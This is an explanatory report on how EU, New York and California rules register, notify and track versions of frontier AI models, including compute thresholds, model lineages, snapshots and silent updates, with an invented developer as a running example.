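# Registration and notice regimes for frontier AI model versions

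## What a model register records and why versions are hard to identify

A frontier AI model register is a public authority's list of the most capable AI models or the companies that develop them. "Frontier model" has no fixed technical meaning, so each law or proposal sets its own threshold, usually based on the amount of computation used in training. Such registers are new for AI but common in other fields. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) lists precedents: American food facilities register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens register with a federal programme, and chemical suppliers in the European Union register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

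Registration, notice and disclosure are separate duties, although people often use the words loosely. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes all three. Registration means an entry in a record that an authority keeps. Under the Act, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register through a state portal, which opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Notice means telling an authority that something has happened or will happen. For example, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it. Disclosure means giving out information, whether or not this creates a register entry. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the example of the transparency report that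 a developer must publish when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

New York registers developers, but a register could instead list each service, model family or version. Choosing what to register is hard because developers change their models all the time and have no common way of naming the changes.

### From a training run to a service

Development starts with a large pre-training run. The developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts its weights (the numbers that store what the network has learned) until it predicts that data well. This run builds the model's general capabilities and has traditionally used most of the computation. Further rounds of training, called post-training, then teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests, write code or reason at length. A developer can post-train the same base model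 many times and get a different model each time. A lineage is all the versions that one developer derives from one large pre-training run.

The developer offers each of these versions as a snapshot, which does not change and has an identifier that customers' software can call. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model, snapshots let customers lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent. Many developers also offer aliases, stable names that they can point to different snapshots over time. Google moves its alias gemini-flash-latest to each new release in that line after giving two weeks' notice by email.

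It is hard to tell from a model's identifier whether it is a snapshot or an alias. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers between the two generations. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* treats this confusion as common. OpenAI lists only the undated gpt-6-astra among the "snapshots and aliases" of its flagship. Google says its stable models "usually don't change".

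Product names identify versions even less precisely. A model family is the set of versions that share a product name, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in a single guide. A shared name does not establish that models came from the same pre-training run.

Users rarely deal with a snapshot on its own. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, tools such as web search, and often a router that sends each request to one of several models. It also chooses the numerical precision at which the model runs. Together with the snapshot, these make up the deployed configuration. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but warns that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the ID stays the same, occasionally causing minor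 differences in behaviour. In *Silent Updates*, a study of what AI companies disclose after release, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects users and that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

### One model over a year

An invented example shows what this does to the phrase "the same model". Suppose that a developer, Alder, offers a chatbot and an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) under the name Heron 3, and makes these changes over twelve months:

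| Month | What Alder does | Product name | Snapshot that answers in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Completes a large pre-training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, post-trains the result and releases it with a safety report | Heron 3 | heron-3-0115 |
| March | Rewrites the system prompt and retrains a safety classifier after users find a way round the refusals | Heron 3 | heron-3-0115 |
| May | Post-trains the January base further, mainly on code, and points the alias heron-3 to the new snapshot | Heron 3 | heron-3-0520 |
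| July | Lowers the numerical precision to save money and routes easy questions to Heron 3 Mini, which comes from a smaller pre-training run of its own | Heron 3 | heron-3-0520 or heron-3-mini-0701 |
| September | Lets the model reason up to ten times longer before it answers | Heron 3 | heron-3-0520 or heron-3-mini-0701 |
| November | Post-trains the January base once more and sells the result under a new name | Heron 4 | heron-4-1103 |

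The number of models Alder offered depends on what is counted. There are two headline product names and two pre-training runs, but the groupings differ. Heron 3 and Heron 4 come from one run, and Heron 3 Mini comes from the other. There are also four snapshots, and the chatbot alone went through at least six deployed configurations.

Someone who tracks only names and weights would miss the March change. The chatbot now refuses different requests, so the refusal rates in the January safety report no longer apply to it. If Alder tells nobody about the change, it is a silent update.

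The change in May causes more trouble for customers. Software that calls the alias heron-3 switches models overnight, while software that calls heron-3-0115 does not. In June, two firms can both truthfully report that they use Heron 3 while running different weights. This also happens with real models. Abraham and Bucknall traced the identifier deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

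After July, two people who ask the same question at the same time may get answers from different snapshots, and even the larger snapshot no longer runs as it did in spring. Cloud hosts add to the variation. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI served an OpenAI open-weight model at a stated low precision, while Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. The September change involves no training, but it could easily raise the model's capabilities by more than the May snapshot did.

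In November, the model gets a new number, and presumably a launch event, for what may be a modest round of post-training. A register that added entries only for new product names would have one for November but none for May. It can also be unclear when a model ends. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days longer.

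### What the record is for

How much of this a register should record depends on what the authority will use it for. If the authority only needs to know which models exist and who is responsible for them, one entry per lineage is enough. Alder's entry would say that it completed a training run of a certain size in January and offers products based on it. Adding the March classifier would clutter the register without serving that purpose.

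Tracing an incident requires far more detail. Suppose that in October a user gets working attack code out of Heron 3. An entry that reads "Heron 3, released in January" points to a snapshot that the chatbot stopped using in May. Investigators would want to know which snapshot answered, which classifier let the request through and how long the model was allowed to reason. A register is unlikely to hold all of that for every conversation, and probably should not. It can hold a dated list of snapshots and configurations, which investigators can use to interpret the developer's own logs. Such a list matters in practice because New York's 72-hour deadline leaves little time to reconstruct half a year of changes. The FDA's medical device database similarly records an identifier, a name, a model and a version, so that the agency can follow a device through its life.

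Safety evaluations pose a narrower problem, because a test result applies to the snapshot tested and the conditions of the test, such as whether safety classifiers were on. Abraham and Bucknall compared the public documents of nine companies that offer models through an API. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed snapshot that outsiders can call, and even then, some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest across several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gave results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but did not connect them to the API snapshot dated 7 August 2025. Outsiders could not trace a model's answer to the relevant evaluation at any of the nine companies. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited it. The study covers only public documents, and the companies may well keep better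 records internally. That would help a register, because an authority could ask for information that already exists.

To enforce the rules, an authority first needs a legal person it can reach. The New York law, as published by the State Senate, therefore requires large developers to provide their addresses, their contacts and, if privately held, the names of everyone who owns five percent or more. This information doesn't cover model versions. But when a duty is triggered by a "substantially modified" model, as New York's transparency report requirement is, someone has to determine the day Heron 3 became one, so the authority also needs a dated record of changes.

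### Why laws select models by computation

A law must first say which models it covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

Training computation serves only as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. *AI Model Registries* says that good tests of those capabilities would be the ideal criterion, but it uses computation because such tests were not yet reliable enough. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives the usual argument that training computation works as a first filter, after which regulators can look more closely, because it correlates with capability and is easier to measure than the other inputs to development. A developer can also estimate it before training starts.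 A computation threshold also exempts nearly all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they do so once or twice a year.

That last advantage is shrinking. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. A register that lists each snapshot separately would presumably need several times as many entries.

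Computation at the time of use is a more basic difficulty. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold may match one above it if it can use much more computation on each answer, as Heron 3 does from September. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or draws many samples. None of the threshold regimes that paper surveys attaches a duty to computation at the time of use. The effect is limited, since an older model cannot make good use of unlimited extra computation without further research and training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* therefore suggests a possible second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy use of computation. *Governing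 AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all computation, in development and in use, with cloud companies keeping the count. It acknowledges that this would be more intrusive, because someone would have to learn what customers use the computation for.

For identifying versions, the threshold has a different weakness. New York counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modification by the developer. If Alder's May update took 10^25 FLOP, the total for the new snapshot is

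3 × 10^26 + 0.1 × 10^26 = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The compute total can only grow, so every version that Alder derives from the January run exceeds the threshold from its first day. The lineage comes under the law once, when it crosses the threshold, and the crossing doesn't show how its versions differ. Heron 3 Mini, which has its own smaller run, may not be covered at all, even though the chatbot serves it under the same name.

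### From the 2023 call to the 2024 design

In July 2023, four months after the release of GPT-4, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them, and wanted to set the threshold for registration at or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4. Developers would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the weights or the data itself. The draft EU AI Act at the time would have put details of such models in a public database, which the three thought would expose trade secrets too much. Under their proposal, it would be unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. They gave "the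 next iteration of GPT-4" as an example but did not define an iteration.

A year later, Hadfield, Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng proposed a design for a register in the report that supplied the precedents at the start of this section. The 2024 design includes no licensing or mandatory safety standards, and it fills in details the essay had left open. A model qualifies for registration if it passes any one of several thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of training, 10^14 tokens (word fragments) of training data, 10^12 parameters active in use, or 10^23 FLOP if its training data or demonstrated abilities concern a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. These are example values, chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024.

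An entry would contain:

- the developer's legal identity and contacts, a unique name for each model version, its deployment date and whether it is still on the market;
- the number of parameters, the computation for training and post-training, the hardware, and an outline of the architecture and the training data;
- how openly the developer shares the model, and how it protects the weights;
- what the model does, what the developer's evaluations found and how the developer monitors the model after release.

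Developers would file before giving the public access. McKernon and colleagues rejected an earlier date because a developer in mid-training cannot yet report capabilities or total computation, and because many models never reach the public. They grant that a model can do harm before release if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of it during testing, and they want governments to look into development eventually. Their choice was therefore based on what a small, new authority could manage in 2024, and it could change as authorities gain staff and experience.

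The proposed regime would rely chiefly on customers for enforcement. A business that uses a qualifying model would have to check that the model is registered, much as an American pharmacy must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. The authority would publish a searchable list with an identifier for each model, issue digital certificates, and fine businesses that ignore the rule. Developers who fail to register would also face fines, but losing their market would be the larger threat. The authority would not need a large inspectorate, but the scheme depends on customers being able to tell what they are buying. A firm that calls the alias heron-3 can confirm that a model named Heron 3 is on the list, but it cannot confirm that today's snapshot is the one in the entry.

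One objection to the whole scheme is that companies decide what counts as a new version. A developer that wants fewer filings can keep one name through many changes, or leave a change unnamed. McKernon and colleagues address part of this problem. They note that GPT-3 began as eight models of very different sizes and had grown to at least fifty, and that an entry for each would burden everybody. They would therefore let developers file similar versions as a family and submit a full entry only for one that clearly exceeds its predecessors. Since developers would then be tempted to put everything into a single family, every member would have to meet the requirements of the most capable one. That is a decent answer to overly broad families, but it does much less about changes like Alder's in March and September, where size, data and training computation stay the same and the developer never declares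 a new version. *FLIPS* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their outputs, cites a 2024 list of open questions that still included tracking versions after deployment. Honest developers would run into the problem as well, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mean different things by an undated name.

Several governments have legislated without settling the question. The EU attaches duties to models above 10^25 FLOP, and China runs an algorithm registry that it announced in 2021. California has required safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027.

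## Filing in the European Union: one notification for each pre-training run

The European Union requires one notification for each pre-training run whose total computation passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer can then release any number of versions based on that run without filing another. The authorities learn most of what they know about individual versions from the Model Report, which developers submit under a voluntary code of practice.

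The AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, into two tiers. In the lower tier, providers (the companies that develop the models, or have them developed, and offer them in the EU under their own name) must keep documentation but do not have to notify anyone. The upper tier consists of models "with systemic risk". Article 51 places a model there if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model above the threshold. Article 52 sets out the procedure. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as of 27 July, shows no change to the article.

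Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with the consultation draft, the law firm Orrick expects further revisions as the technology advances.

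### Estimating the computation and notifying the Commission

A provider should estimate the training computation before the large pre-training run begins, because it has to plan the run and reserve hardware by then anyway. The guidelines describe two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that speed that training actually uses (U):

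C = N × L × H × U

The second works from the design of the model. For some large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the computation is roughly six times the number of parameters (P) times the number of training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Providers may use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report.

The estimate should cover all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including post-training. If the provider generates training data and does not publish it, the computation used to generate that data also counts, even for samples the provider throws away. The estimate does not include safety tests, failed experiments, or the original training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from.

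If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The two weeks start when the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold, so the Commission can receive a notification before training begins. A provider with a lower estimate must keep tracking its computation throughout the model's life, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has passed or will pass the threshold.

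The notification can be short. The guidelines call in particular for the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider reached it, including any approximations. They do not call for a snapshot identifier or a list of planned versions, and there may be no version to name at that stage.

Providers file through EU SEND, a platform the European Commission uses to receive confidential documents. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must also use it for incident reports, requests for reassessment and the safety documents that the code of practice requires.

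If the Commission learns of a model that a provider should have notified it about, it can place the model in the upper tier and fine the provider. It can also designate a model that falls below the computation threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

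### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the upper tier despite the computation used to train it, but the provider carries the burden of proof. Its most natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which it can support with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecast results. The Commission will also consider how far the computation exceeds the threshold. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission believes that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing.

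This argument should get easier to make over time for a model just above 10^25 FLOP, since the most advanced models keep improving. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the upper-tier duties. In a statement included in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition of the full text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its existing tools, such as raising the threshold or giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the classification.

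Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission plans to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends a draft decision and hears the provider. If it then rejects them, the model counts as an upper-tier model from the moment it met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the upper-tier duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

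Oddly, this means that Article 52 requires a provider to tell the Commission about a much more capable later version only if the provider has successfully contested the classification. A provider that accepts the classification may still have such a duty under the Code.

### What counts as the same model

The European Commission acknowledges that developers compress, merge and retrain models in ways that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore reads "model" broadly: a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The EU's unit of registration is therefore the lineage. In the Alder example, Heron 3 and Heron 4 are one model, and Heron 3 Mini is another.

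A quantised version, which runs at lower numerical precision, is the same model as the original. A version that the developer retrains from the existing base is also the same model, however much its behaviour changes. If the developer starts again with a new large pre-training run, the result is a new model, even if it keeps the old name.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. The guidelines list it among the techniques that blur the boundaries between models, which suggests that a distilled version can belong to the same lifecycle as its parent. But if the distilled model has a large pre-training run of its own, that run should begin a new lifecycle. The counting rules seem to allow for both cases, since they exclude the computation for training the parent "whether or not the parent model coincides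 with the concerned model".

This exclusion could let capable models escape notification. Suppose Alder trains a small model on answers from Heron 3, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The small model's total includes the computation used to generate those answers, unless Alder publishes them, but not the computation used to train Heron 3. The small model could therefore gain much of Heron 3's ability and still stay below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would then have to notice the model itself and designate it.

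Merging raises a similar problem. If Alder averages the weights of two models from different pre-training runs, the guidelines tell it to add up the computation used for both, but they do not specify which model's lifecycle the merged model belongs to.

The broad reading avoids arguments about whether an update is large enough to create a new model, and a developer gains nothing by renaming a version or leaving it unnamed. It also fits the Act's requirement that providers assess risks throughout a model's life. But a notification soon goes out of date if the developer keeps post-training the same base.

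The reading also affects older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this extension to such a model's entire lifecycle. A version released in 2026 therefore appears to get the 2027 deadline too if it derives from one of those models.

### A model that passes the threshold after release

Suppose that Alder plans the pre-training run for Heron 3 Mini with 4,000 chips. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and they will run for 5.0 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days, at 40% of that speed. The run will then take

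4,000 × (5.0 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

Alder expects to use another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on post-training, for a total of 9.5 × 10^24. This is below the threshold, so Alder does not notify the Commission, and it releases the model in July. If the true total is 30% higher than the estimate, it is about 1.2 × 10^25, and the model is over the threshold without Alder knowing it. Alder should document its assumptions and keep comparing the estimate with the compute it actually uses.

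On 3 August, Alder approves another round of post-training to improve the model's mathematics. It will spend 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP on generating worked solutions, keep the best tenth of them, and spend 0.4 × 10^24 on training the model with those. If only the solutions that Alder keeps counted, the total would be just under the threshold:

(8.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.08) × 10^24 = 9.98 × 10^24 FLOP.

But the discarded solutions count as well, so the total is

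(8.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.8) × 10^24 = 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

Alder knows this on 3 August, so it must notify the Commission by 17 August, even if the compute used will not reach 10^25 FLOP until September. It reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP through EU SEND and explains that it calculated the pre-training compute from chip use and estimated the rest. It does not have to report the compute for each snapshot, which is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for July's and will be 1.07 × 10^25 for the next. Because the two snapshots are the same model, the upper-tier duties presumably extend to the July snapshot once the total passes the threshold.

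Alder has a good case for contesting. Its Heron 3 took about 28 times as much computation, so Heron 3 Mini is unlikely to be among the most advanced models unless distillation or clever post-training has made it unusually strong. If Alder doesn't contest, this is the only notification it has to file under Article 52 for this lineage, even if a further round of training in December doubled the total computation.

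### When another company modifies the model

The rule is different when a company modifies another provider's model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation.

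A third of the computation used to train Heron 3 is 10^26 FLOP. If Birch, another invented company, fine-tunes Heron 3 with less than that, it normally doesn't have to file a notification. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

A fallback threshold applies to modifiers that neither know nor can estimate how much computation was used to train the original model. If the original is in the upper tier, the fallback is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For Birch, this is one-thirtieth of the ordinary threshold. Birch therefore has a strong reason to ask Alder for the figure, and Alder can put companies that build on its model at a disadvantage by keeping the figure secret.

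If Birch does pass the threshold, the guidelines presume that its version is also in the upper tier. Like an original provider, Birch must notify the Commission and give its estimate and method. Its other paperwork is lighter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a modifier has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines do not limit the upper-tier duties in this way, so Birch would have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the modified model.

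It can be unclear who the modifier is. If Birch sends training data to Alder and Alder's servers adjust the weights, the guidelines call for a case-by-case judgement in which control over the weights may matter. The AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, addressed the subject again in a 2026 Q&A. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the answer depends on the level of modification and on who has operational control of the resulting system.

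Alder could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to retrain Heron 3 without filing a new notification, while Birch would have to file one for using little more than half as much. The Commission's reason is that Alder can't foresee the risks of a modification that large by someone else, whereas Alder's own changes fall under its continuing duty to assess the model. That makes sense, but the Commission then needs some other way to find out what Alder has changed.

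### Model Reports and the return of versions

The Code of Practice gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is optional, but upper-tier providers that do not sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information, including about changes to their models. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

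Signatories commit to writing two main safety documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. The Model Report applies that framework to one model, and signatories send it to the AI Office unredacted except where national security laws require redactions. A separate Model Documentation Form covers technical facts that the AI Office can request.

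In the Model Report, the provider describes the versions it offers, uses or is about to release, and explains how they differ in safeguards and systemic risk. It supplies the system prompt, evaluation results with comparisons across versions, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also outlines its plans to develop the model over the next six months. Most importantly, it must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The Code does not prescribe a format for identifying versions, so a provider could presumably describe them by name, date or purpose.

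One report can cover several models if the AI Office could not understand the risk assessment of one without the others. The deadlines are as follows:

| Event | What the provider files | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The provider knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notification under Article 52 | Within two weeks |
| The provider approves its Framework | Safety and Security Framework | Approval within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release; filing within five business days of approval |
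| The provider releases the model | Model Report | By the time of release |
| The provider approves an updated report | Updated Model Report with a dated list of changes | Within five business days of approval |
| Six months pass without an update for one of the provider's most capable models | Updated Model Report | At least every six months, with exceptions |

A provider can file a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the provider must submit an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

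The six-month rule is mainly a backstop, because a provider must update a report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include material changes in capabilities through further post-training, new tools or more computation during use. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

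For Heron 3, this trigger covers several changes that the notification misses. The May snapshot, which had extra training on code, is a clear candidate if its abilities changed materially, and so is the longer reasoning that Alder allows from September. The way round the refusals that users found in March could undermine the justification if Alder had relied on those refusals. The lower precision in July probably would not undermine it. Alder makes the first judgement about what is material, so the AI Office may not hear about a change that Alder considers minor until the next report.

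The AI Office can also receive an updated report after Alder releases the new version to the public. Alder must complete and approve the report before release, but then has five business days to file it. If Alder approves the report and releases the version on the same Monday, it can file as late as the following Monday.

A provider can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider has identified. The rule applies only to a provider's most capable models, so a company that replaces its flagship every few months may rarely have to file the update.

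### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The last exception spares providers from repeating work on models that are no more dangerous than ones they have already assessed. The provider first chooses a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have a Model Report at the AI Office and have been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The provider must also know the reference model well. Under the Code, a provider is presumed to know its own models well, but for anyone else's it must have all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights. There must also be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

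The provider then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. For each risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk. The provider can ignore small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
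- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

Heron 3 Mini would probably qualify if Alder used the January snapshot of Heron 3 as the reference. Alder would still have to file a Model Report for Heron 3 Mini that justifies the comparison, but it would not need independent external evaluators or have to publish a summary of the report. If the reference model later lost its status, Alder would have six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

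In most places, the Code uses "model" loosely to mean whichever versions together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that many people use. For comparisons like this one, however, "model" means a single version. Otherwise, Alder could compare Heron 3 Mini with a family whose members have very different abilities. The test's main weakness is that it relies on lightweight benchmarks that the provider runs itself. The provider must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error, but the Code does not say how wide.

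### The public list and enforcement since August 2026

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of upper-tier models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so, since its page for the article links to the guidelines but not to a list. Outsiders might learn little about versions even from a complete list, because the Commission could put all the descendants of one pre-training run under a single entry. The version details are in the Model Reports, and providers only have to publish summaries of those where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

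The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it with fines until a year later. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers that became available on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

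During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its preferred first tool, to be continued and perhaps intensified after August, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. It is not clear whether the AI Office has used any formal power since August. This approach may suit rules whose key terms, such as "material" change, still need to be worked out case by case. But it also means that much of the practical meaning of those terms will emerge in conversations that other providers and the public can't see.

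## Filing in New York and California: a developer statement and a report for each new model

New York and California largely let developers decide which changes to a model require a new report. Both states require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and both expect the largest developers to write their own test for "substantially modified". New York also requires those developers to register, but the registration describes the company, not its models.

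The two laws are similar by design. When New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the Act closer to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws now require identical transparency reports. SB 53 has no equivalent to New York's registration.

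### New York's disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that passed that threshold in 2026 therefore needs a statement by 1 January 2027, while one that first passes it in 2027 has until the start of 2028.

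The statement goes to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The text of the section, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), lists these contents:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
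- its owners, which for a privately held company means everyone who holds five percent or more or did so in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one only holders of fifty percent or more;
- three contacts, in order, for inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies.

The list does not include models or versions, so a developer could release ten models in a year and its statement would still be accurate. However, the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could apparently ask for a list of models on its form without new legislation. DIGIT can also make regulations, which may add reporting or publication requirements, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

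A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. The ownership trigger is odd because the listed contents do not identify any model. Corporate events will probably cause most early renewals. A developer does not have to file again when it replaces its flagship model, but a private developer presumably does when an investor buys six percent of it, because its list of owners is then out of date.

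DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. A business could use the list to check whether its supplier has registered, but not whether a particular model has an entry. The list would therefore not support the customer checks that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

Registered developers also pay the cost of administering the Act, which the department divides among them in "pro rata shares". The section does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue or something else. Since few companies qualify, each could pay a substantial part.

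If a developer fails to file, or fails to correct false information, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any share of the costs that the developer owes. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. If a large developer does not publish or transmit a required document, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Wiley counts the disclosure statement among those documents. Infobae reported in November that a state spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would act against companies that do not register.

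Large frontier developers must file, but the penalty clause refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define. The sensible reading is that the clause covers only those required to file.

### When registration begins

New York began accepting registrations in November 2026, but the legal duty to register starts on 1 January 2027, when section 1428 takes effect. That date is also the deadline, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) confirms. A developer that has not filed in December 2026 is therefore not late, and the daily penalty should not start to run before January. In September, Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) incorrectly described registration as compulsory from November.

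National Law Review describes three steps: setting up access to the portal, confirming that the person filing may act for the developer, and submitting the required information. Neither that guide nor EconoTimes mentions any question about individual models. A developer should still work from the portal's form, because DIGIT may ask for more than section 1428 lists.

New York's authorities are still hiring. In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identified Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, as DIGIT's first full-time employee. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and was still recruiting for it. An office of this size can handle a short statement from each of a few companies but would struggle with an entry for every model snapshot.

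### What the transparency report contains

In both laws, the transparency report is the requirement that deals with models, and it applies to all frontier developers, including those with less than $500 million in revenue. The Assembly's text of the New York bill, which the New York State Senate publishes, requires a developer to post the report on its website before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

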